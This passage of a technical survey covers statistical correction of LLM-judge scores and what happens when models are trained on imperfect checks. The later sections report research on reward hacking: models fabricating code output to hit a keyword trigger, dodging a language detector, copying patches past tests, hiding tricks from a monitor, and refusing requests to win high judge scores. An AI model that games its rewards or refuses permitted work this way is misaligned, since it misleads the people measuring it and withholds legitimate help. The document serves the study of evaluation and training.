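- Prediction-powered inference: p(1 − p)/n + (θ(1 − T) + (1 − θ)F − (p − θ)²)/m

The Rogan–Gladen estimator is unstable with a poor judge because its variance includes the factor 1/J², which is 25 at J = 0.2. The table applies the formulas to the example, with 100 labels and 10,000 other verdicts.

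| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| The 100 labels alone | 4.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 3.5 |

So with a fairly good judge and 10,000 verdicts, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is slightly worse than an estimate from the 100 labels alone. It uses the labels only to estimate T and F, and doesn't directly use the fact that 60 of the 100 labelled outputs were correct. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, here about 0.7, which falls to zero if the verdicts are useless. The Rogan–Gladen estimator is mainly attractive when a developer hopes to reuse old labels without collecting new ones.

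Skipping the correction can mislead even when the judge agrees closely with people. In the example, the raw rate of 62% has a standard error of 0.5 points, so its 95% interval of about 61% to 63% excludes the true 60%. Collecting more verdicts would narrow the interval around the wrong value. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated statistical tests on raw judge scores and found too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of false positives was greatest when agreement between judge and people was "almost perfect".

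When labels are very scarce, some bias may be worth accepting. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate θ, T and F together, but restrict T and F to a range that is plausible given the labelled outputs. This reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence.

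### Why old error rates may not fit a new model

Reusing T and F saves labels only if the judge treats every model's outputs the same way. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that it often won't, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to detect.

Suppose a developer measures a judge on model A, which is correct 60% of the time, and finds that it accepts 90% of correct outputs (T) and 20% of incorrect ones (F). Model B is correct only 55% of the time, but its errors are more convincing. The judge still accepts 90% of B's correct outputs but also accepts 40% of its incorrect ones, so it accepts 0.9 × 55% + 0.4 × 45% = 67.5% of B's outputs overall. Correcting this with A's error rates gives B an estimated accuracy of (0.675 − 0.20) / 0.7 = 68%. B therefore appears to be 8 points more accurate than A, although it is actually 5 points less accurate.

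Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two judges graded answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
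| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The differences between the two models are within the margin of error in mathematics but not in biology, where one comparison that reused error rates gave a confident but wrong result about which model was better. Gemma 4 might be lenient toward its own family's mistakes, but Mistral Large was also much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers. In Fiedler's simulations, once J differed by 0.3 between two models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one.

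Code judges show similar differences. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 90% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 73% of its own. A preference for its own work can't explain this, because the same model wrote both programs in each pair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did worse on Gemini's pairs (61%) than on its own (73%). The two models' pairs came from different problems, though, and a stronger model produces a mixture of right and wrong answers only on harder problems.

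Whether a person or a model wrote the code also seems to affect a judge's verdict. In Crupi and colleagues' study, GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of all the Java functions that passed their tests, but only about 53% of the human-written ones, all of which passed. It must therefore have accepted more than 72% of the passing functions that models wrote.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before reusing any error rates. This requires collecting labels for each model, which reuse was meant to avoid.

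### The factor-of-two bound

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of reliable labels needed by more than half.

An example shows where the half comes from. A model is right on 90% of its outputs, and a judge's verdicts on them are right 90% of the time. A judge that accepted every output would be this accurate but save no labels. The most useful judge with this accuracy makes only false rejections, so out of 100 outputs it rejects the 10 wrong ones and 10 correct ones.

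Every output the judge accepts is correct, so all the uncertainty is in the 20 it rejects, half of which are wrong. Without the judge, each label has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With unlimited free verdicts, only the rejected fifth contributes to the variance, which falls to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The developer therefore needs 0.05/0.09, or 56%, as many labels for the same precision, or 556 instead of 1,000.

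For a model with accuracy θ of at least 50%, the same calculation gives 2(1 − θ) × 1/4 divided by θ(1 − θ), which simplifies to 1/(2θ). This is 56% at θ = 0.9 and 51% at θ = 0.99, and it never falls below 50% because θ can't exceed 1.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt found in experiments that the savings were even smaller than the bound allows. The bound matters most when a new model is better than any available judge, which is also when developers most want a cheap evaluation. It doesn't apply when the judge is more accurate than the model. This happens when a strong judge grades an older model, and it may happen when checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

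A more accurate judge doesn't guarantee a large saving either. The judge in the running example is right on 86% of the outputs of a model that is right on 60%, and the squared correlation between its verdicts and the labels is about 0.5. With unlimited verdicts, tuned prediction-powered inference reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation, so this judge also saves only half. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) reports simulations with a higher correlation of 0.9, in which 500 labels and 1,000 additional verdicts were as informative as about 1,100 labels. With a correlation of 0.1, the verdicts added almost nothing.

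Arawjo suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The judge in the example meets the 0.4 threshold, but GPT-4-turbo's verdicts on Java have a squared correlation of about 0.05, which is below both thresholds.

### From checkable work to the rest

Neither correction lets us use test results on search programs to correct a judge's scores on explanations for beginners. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the work being evaluated, and a set of tested programs contains no explanations. The Rogan–Gladen estimator needs T and F to be the same for programs and explanations, which data on programs alone can't confirm. Suppose the judge accepts 62% of the explanations. Using the rates measured on programs, the estimator would conclude that 60% of the explanations are good. If the judge really accepts 80%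 of good explanations and 50% of bad ones, only 40% are good.

Tasks with checks also tend to have a definite answer, which could help a judge because it can solve the problem itself and compare answers. It can't do this with an explanation, since two good explanations may have little in common.

The evidence is mixed on whether a judge's accuracy transfers. In Fiedler's results, J fell sharply from mathematics to biology, even though both sets of questions came from the same benchmark and had reference answers. If accuracy doesn't carry over between two checkable subjects, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to work that has no check.

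Some judges that do well on general preferences do poorly on code. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) tested 13 automated judges, some of them among the leaders on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. On three kinds of coding task, the judges agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. Transfer here is in the opposite direction, from mostly open-ended work to code, but the result shows that a judge with a good record in one area can do poorly in another.

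Crupi and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they also had models rate summaries of code, which no test can score. GPT-4-turbo agreed poorly with the tests on whether code was correct, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. It agreed much better with people on whether a summary covered the code, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.58 and 0.63. The two statistics aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who had judged GPT-4-turbo by its results on code would have underestimated it on summaries. Describing what code does may be easier for a model than detecting a missing case.

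However, GPT-4-turbo was the best judge on both tasks, so the ranking of judges carried over better than their accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that better problem solvers are generally better judges in all three of their subject areas, so general ability seems to help a judge on many kinds of tasks. But weaknesses carry over too, since Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes on both the sentence questions and a set of pairwise preferences.

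A judge can also disagree with tests because it measures something else. On *DevBench* (2026), a code-completion benchmark, GPT-5.5 passed the most tests, but a judge that scored relevance and helpfulness preferred completions from Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Medium 3.5, which passed fewer. These scores don't show whether the judge was right about helpfulness, and more test results wouldn't either.

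Collecting more verdicts from the same judge may not show whether it is biased. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, study judges that compare two answers and may favour longer or more elaborate ones. Suppose a judge prefers an elaborate explanation to a plain one 73% of the time. The elaborate explanation may be better, or the two may be equally good and the judge biased. In the standard model of paired comparisons, the judge's preference depends only on the sum of quality and bias, so the verdicts on every pair would be the same in either case. Xu, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 26 times as many comparisons and learned nothing more about how much of the sum was bias.

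There are two ways to test whether a judge favors long or elaborate answers regardless of quality. One is to have people label a few answers and check whether correcting the judge for length brings it closer to their labels. The other is to write the same content in a plain and an elaborate version. Both versions are then equal in quality, so any consistent preference is bias. In this second test, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate version every time. The strongest judges showed little or no such bias, which is some evidence that better judges are also fairer on open-ended work.

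Pairs of this kind let a developer partly check the judge, even where no check exists for the work itself. They can show whether the judge favours length or formatting, but not whether it recognises an explanation that would confuse a beginner. Measuring that requires people to rate a random sample of the explanations. Prediction-powered inference can then combine their ratings with the judge's verdicts on the rest. The ratings become the reference standard, however, and the EuroExec study found that even experts often disagree. Results on search programs can still help the developer decide which judge to try first.

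## What happens when a model is trained on the verdicts

The fifth premise is that verdicts stay reliable when developers train a model on them. An error rate describes the outputs it was measured on, but training makes outputs that earn reward more common. If some incorrect outputs earn reward, they can become more common too, and the measured rate is then out of date.

### How errors weaken the signal

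Suppose first that the error rates stay fixed and each output that passes the check earns a reward of 1. As before, the check accepts a share T of correct outputs and a share F of incorrect ones, so their average rewards are T and F. The average reward over all outputs is the acceptance rate from the previous section, F + Jθ, where J = T − F and θ is the share of outputs that are correct.

DeepSeek's training method subtracts the group's average from each reward. On average, this leaves

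- T − (F + Jθ) = J(1 − θ) for a correct output, and
- F − (F + Jθ) = −Jθ for an incorrect one.

With a perfect check, J is 1 and the two values are 1 − θ and −θ. As long as J is positive, errors of this kind shrink the signal by the factor J without changing its direction. If T is 90%, F is 20% and 60% of attempts are correct, a correct output gets +0.28 instead of +0.40, and an incorrect one gets −0.42 instead of −0.60.

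The method then divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, so the gap between correct and incorrect outputs becomes J/σ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this gap to predict the course of training. If J is positive, the share of correct outputs grows until incorrect ones disappear. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, it gets steadily worse. On this theory, random errors affect how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. A J of 0.5 would roughly double the number of steps.

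To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python tasks and flipped some of the tests' verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of 594 tasks.

| J | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
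| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of J had the predicted effect. Every run stopped after 1,410 steps, so it is unknown whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one.

The two runs with J = 0.3 differ because of σ. When the check rejects most correct programs and accepts no wrong ones, few attempts pass, so σ is small and each pass gets a large weight. At the model's starting accuracy, J/σ is 1.56 for that run and 0.68 for the run with only false acceptances. The formula doesn't fully explain the gains, though, because J/σ is 1.54 for the run with J = 0.7, which gained nearly twice as much as the run with only false rejections.

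Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model (a KL penalty). Training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower J means lower accuracy at that point. With this penalty, random errors therefore reduce the model's final accuracy, and more training steps won't recover it.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. It reached 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. J is 0.4 at that error rate, and the theory predicts only slower learning.

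A developer who knows the error rates can also correct for them. Replacing each reward r with (r − F)/J restores an average of 1 for correct outputs and 0 for incorrect ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives this kind of correction and another that needs only the false rejection rate. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule with real checks. Both corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct.

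### Errors that a model can learn to cause

That assumption fails for the search task because the flawed binary search passes a test suite without repeated values every time, not on a random share of attempts. In Rad and colleagues' model of training, when several correct solutions earn the same reward, the one that the language model wrote most often at the start replaces the rest. The update depends only on the reward, so the same should hold for an incorrect program that always passes. If a language model starts out writing the flawed search more often than a correct one, training could make the flawed version its standard answer.

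The effect of an error on training depends on whether the model can learn to cause it:

- A *random error* is equally likely whatever the output contains, so the model cannot learn to cause it.
- A *persistent error* affects the same outputs every time. The model may still not learn to seek it, for instance because it helps on only one task.
- An *exploitable error* is a false acceptance that the model can learn to produce on purpose.

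*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared such errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums perfectly, so the team could deliberately add errors to the check and still measure true accuracy. They trained two models for 500 steps each. Before training, the models got about 21% and 16% of the sums right.

| Error added to the check | Qwen3-1.7B after training | OLMo3-7B after training |
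|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

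Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo had not made up the difference after 500 steps. Persistent false rejections also delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid the layout the check rejected. Even a check that rejected every correct answer in English only slowed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to pad its output with repeated words that confused the language detector.

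When the check accepted near misses, the models learned to exploit it, and its false acceptance rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 training steps. Nearly every attempt then earned the same reward, so the models had little to learn from and their accuracy levelled off.

The two keywords had different effects because models use them in different kinds of answers. A model that opens with "Certainly" usually goes on to solve the sum as normal. The models rewarded for "python" wrote code instead, then made up the number the code would print.

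Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage. They take all outputs that contain the trigger and average the advantages that a perfect check would have given them. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are better than average. They then trained OLMo with a series of three-word phrases as triggers:

| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
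|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Rewarding a common phrase that had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. In the last row, the model repeated its instructions over and over. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was rarer at the start. Training on correct answers made it rarer still, so the faulty reward hardly ever applied.

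A developer could not have predicted these outcomes from the initial error rate. At the start of a run that later collapses, the false acceptance rate can be very low, so J is close to 1. In another test, the team halved the range of accepted near misses by accepting only those above the right answer or only those below it. These checks make strictly fewer errors than the original, yet they produced worse models, especially with OLMo. A one-sided reward probably teaches a model to overestimate or underestimate.

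Some persistent false acceptances did little harm. When the check accepted wrong answers of a certain length, the models mostly didn't learn to aim for that length, and accuracy just rose more slowly. The models also ignored the "python" trigger when it worked half the time. Solving the sum earns more reward on average than using a trigger that works half the time, at least once a model can solve most sums.

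Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty check did not harm it.

### Training on a weak test suite

The errors in these experiments were artificial. In July 2026 Zhang published an experiment on the errors of a real test suite, the original MBPP tests. One set of training runs used these tests as the reward, and the other used the much larger set of additional tests from MBPP+. The two sets of runs otherwise matched, with the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, 250 tasks, five random seeds, 400 steps and amount of computation. Zhang fixed the main analysis before collecting the data and scored both sets of models with the additional tests on 292 held-out tasks.

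The weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the stronger tests, but the models trained on the stronger tests were only 0.20 points ahead on the held-out tasks (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). As reported earlier, about half of the programs that failed only the additional tests had verified bugs, so overly strict tests don't fully explain the difference in reward. The weak tests therefore rewarded many buggy programs without measurably harming the model.

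The held-out result is weaker evidence than it looks, because training with either suite raised accuracy by only about 2 points on the 292 tasks. Zhang's upper bound on the gap, 0.75 points, is more than a third of that gain.

Zhang's other measurements suggest that the model did not learn to exploit the weak tests. About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the additional tests both early in training and at the end. The untrained model already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. On the task with the largest persistent group of wrong programs, all 55 were different, so the model was not reusing one that had passed.

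One likely reason is that these errors are specific to particular tasks. On 77 tasks with weak tests, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. A word like "Certainly" earned reward on every sum, but a bug that the tests miss on one MBPP task usually doesn't help on another.

Two other small models gave similar results during training. For these two, Zhang also doubled training to 800 steps and again found no growth in the share of wrongly rewarded programs. That finding is fairly solid for one model, but for the other, the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

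The experiment can't show what would happen with larger models, longer training or harder tasks. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may be too weak to find the gaps in a test suite, and short exercises give it few chances to do so. The Arctic-SWE study, which used tasks from real software projects, did find a benefit from training on repaired suites.

Other persistent errors do more harm even though the model cannot seek them out. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that replaced reference answers in mathematics with a model's own mistakes. Replacing 10% of the answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on average, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. When a reference answer is wrong, the check accepts a wrong answer and also rejects the right one, whereas a weak test suite still rewards correct programs.

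Weak test suites make progress look greater than it is, even if they do no other harm, and finding the worst ones takes little compute. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task before training and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. These counts predicted fairly well where wrong programs would later earn reward (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of these cases, although for some of those tasks the additional tests are at fault.

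### Training on a judge's scores

The same judge grades every task, so a model that learns to exploit one weakness can earn reward for it on all of them. The fine-tuned answer judge in an earlier section ended up rewarding gibberish. Gupta and Joshi report that models can get some judges to approve empty answers.

Such a weakness can take a while to show. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to see which ones a model would find. According to Gupta and Joshi, models exploited six of eight biases, taking between 68 and 478 steps. A 100-step trial could therefore have made several of these biased judges look safe.

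When training uses a real judge, researchers need another standard to measure how far the reward has drifted from quality. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, using one judge to score the answers against a rubric for each question. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models that were not used in training checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

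Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of each. Every 25 steps during training, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used for training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
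| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise could come from the judge's ordinary mistakes, which make up a larger share of new credits when the answers stop improving and fewer credits reflect real progress. But if the weak judge's error rates had stayed fixed, its average reward would have stayed close to F + Jθ and levelled off when the panel's scores did, whereas it kept climbing. With the weak judge, the medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the strong judge it was still rising at the end.

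The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the kinds of mistake were nearly the same. Both judges credited a criterion when an answer met only part of it, implied the required content without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the required point. Each kind accounted for roughly a third of the cases.

Even a judge that makes few mistakes can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. When it compared the same answers without rubrics, it preferred the original model's on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

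The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A longer answer therefore has more chances to include the rewarded items and loses little for its mistakes. However, Mahmoud and colleagues found only a correlation and did not test whether changing the weights would fix the problem. They also ran each configuration only once, and the reference was again a panel of models, not people.

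A stronger judge kept aside as a reference can also be fooled. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to reproduce these scores, then trained other models on the smaller judges' verdicts. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do from the reference judge's reasoning.

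The two kinds of judge agreed with the reference judge almost equally well on a fixed set of answers, but training models on them had very different results. When models were trained on the judges that scored immediately, their rewards from those judges kept rising while their scores from the reference judge fell. Models trained on the reasoning judges got very high scores from the reference judge too.

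The models got these high scores by learning to refuse requests and present the refusal as the right response, not by giving better answers. The reference judge rated these refusals highly, and so did GPT-4.1, the usual judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing tasks, a model with 8 billion parameters beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models.

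The reasoning judges had learned from the reference judge, so it is not surprising that they all wrongly approved the same output. GPT-4.1 also approved it. That model comes from the same company as the reference judge but had no part in the training, so its approval suggests that different judges can share a weakness even when one did not learn directly from the other.

### Whether a fixed reward can last

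The Qwen Team draws a general conclusion from problems like these. In *The Verification Horizon* (published in June 2026), it argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model's abilities grow. A good reward, in its view, has to meet three criteria:

- *scalability*: it is cheap enough to produce for every training attempt;
- *faithfulness*: it reflects what the user really wanted;
- *robustness*: it stays accurate on unusual outputs and under pressure from a model in training.

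The team thinks most rewards meet only two of three criteria: scalability, faithfulness to what users want, and robustness to exploitation. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they cover little of what users want. Model judges are scalable and faithful but can be exploited. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but nobody can hire enough of them to grade every attempt.

The team therefore combines rewards. Before training, the task-quality judge described earlier removes coding tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. These faults were much more common among tasks that a Qwen model never solved, so a developer who kept the unsolved tasks as valuable hard cases would have kept many broken ones. Filtering improved a model's results on two coding benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

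During training, a monitor reviews how the model reached its solution, including the commands it ran, the websites it visited and the files it changed. A model can pass even good tests by copying a patch from the project's website. In one analysis, the model retrieved an existing solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72% of those passed, compared with 60% overall. The monitor reduces the reward when it finds such conduct. An AI reviewer regularly reads recent attempts and adds any new tricks to the monitor's list.

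The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench for models trained with and without the monitor. The last row adds the first two.

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no suspicious conduct | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, suspicious conduct | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor passed more often, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen it, even though it was the worse model if passes with suspicious conduct don't count. However, the same kind of monitor both penalized suspicious conduct and measured it, so the 0.56% would not include any trick that the model trained with the monitor had learned to hide. The 20-point rise in clean passes is harder to attribute to hidden tricks, but some of it could also be undetected copying.

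For web pages, the Qwen Team found that judges that looked only at code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and that models trained on those scores learned to write longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through the finished page in a browser didn't have this problem, and training on its scores produced better models.

Zhang's experiment shows that a flawed reward can stay useful for a while with a weak model. The weak MBPP tests stayed the same for 400 steps, and for 800 in other runs, without any sign that the models were learning to exploit them. This is compatible with the Qwen Team's claim that no fixed reward lasts, because that claim is about models whose abilities keep growing, and Zhang's models barely improved.

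The claim is still broader than the evidence for it. A fixed reward can fail in two ways. The model can solve every task, so that all attempts get the same reward and it stops learning. This would eventually happen even with a perfect check, and the remedy is harder tasks. The model can also exploit the reward, but only if the reward has an error that the model can find and reproduce. The Qwen Team found such errors in its own coding and web-page rewards, but that doesn't prove that every reward has one that a model can find. Exact arithmetic checks probably don't, although even Lean's kernel needed repairs this year after models found ways to prove false statements.

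### The pattern across 58 studies

The 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed mostly show that random errors slow learning, exploitable false acceptances lead to a plateau or a collapse, and persistent errors that the model can't exploit either reduce accuracy somewhat or do little damage. A check's error rate matters less than whether the model can find and repeatedly exploit the errors.

Accuracy on a fixed dataset is a rough guide to how useful a judge will be in training. In one study, judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, a judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark, but training with it produced better models.

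The evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were in mathematics. Several of the main results depend on a single run or a single pairing of model and judge.

Relying on Qwen models is a particular problem because they sometimes improve with rewards that contain no information. One study rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, so J was zero, and its score on a mathematics benchmark still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

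Researchers disagree about why a Qwen model can improve when trained with a faulty check. The model may have seen the benchmark before, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from their first 60%, while a Llama model could reconstruct 3.8%. Others attribute the improvement to a side effect of the training method that strengthens habits the model already has. Whatever the cause, the improvement does not show that the check was good enough.

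Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on checks for agents, meaning models that use tools to work through long tasks. The Qwen Team's experiments with its monitor provide some of the missing evidence, but they also use Qwen models.

### Keeping an independent check beside the reward

A developer can test the fifth premise during training by rescoring some of the model's outputs with a check that isn't used in the reward. Suppose the reward for the search task comes from three tests that together accept every correct program and 20% of the incorrect ones. At the start, half of the programs are correct, so 60% pass. After training, 90% pass. If the tests' error rates haven't changed, 87.5% of the programs are now correct.

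The developer then runs the same programs on arrays full of repeated values, compares their answers with those of a left-to-right scan, and finds that only 55% of the programs are correct. In every hundred programs, the three tests must be accepting 35 of the 45 incorrect ones, so their false acceptance rate has risen from 20% to 78%. The tests have not changed, and a developer who looked only at the reward would have seen excellent progress.

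Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers always report such an independent score beside the training reward, along with both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar check for work that no test can score. Every 20 steps, the judge used for training and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers. The researchers track the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. They note that the stronger judge "is not ground truth".

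Developers can also use an independent score to decide when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the training reward was highest at or near the end, but the panel's scores peaked well before that. The researchers also tried a warning sign that needs no second judge, which compares how likely the model is to write certain answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's scores.

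The developer could repair the reward instead of stopping training. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so the rubric varies from step to step. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to fix a rubric's faults before training begins. A developer could use both methods together.

The developer could also let the independent check supply some of the rewards. Egashira and colleagues tried this by alternating between the faulty check and the perfect one. Using the perfect check at every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. Once a check supplies rewards, it is no longer independent, so the developer needs another one to measure progress.

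Another check is easy to write for the search task, but a developer may have only other judges to check open-ended work. The results with GPT-4.1 show that these judges can share a weakness. People therefore need to read some of the outputs, even when all the scores are good. Liu, Yu and colleagues read their models' outputs and discovered that the best-scoring models were refusing requests.
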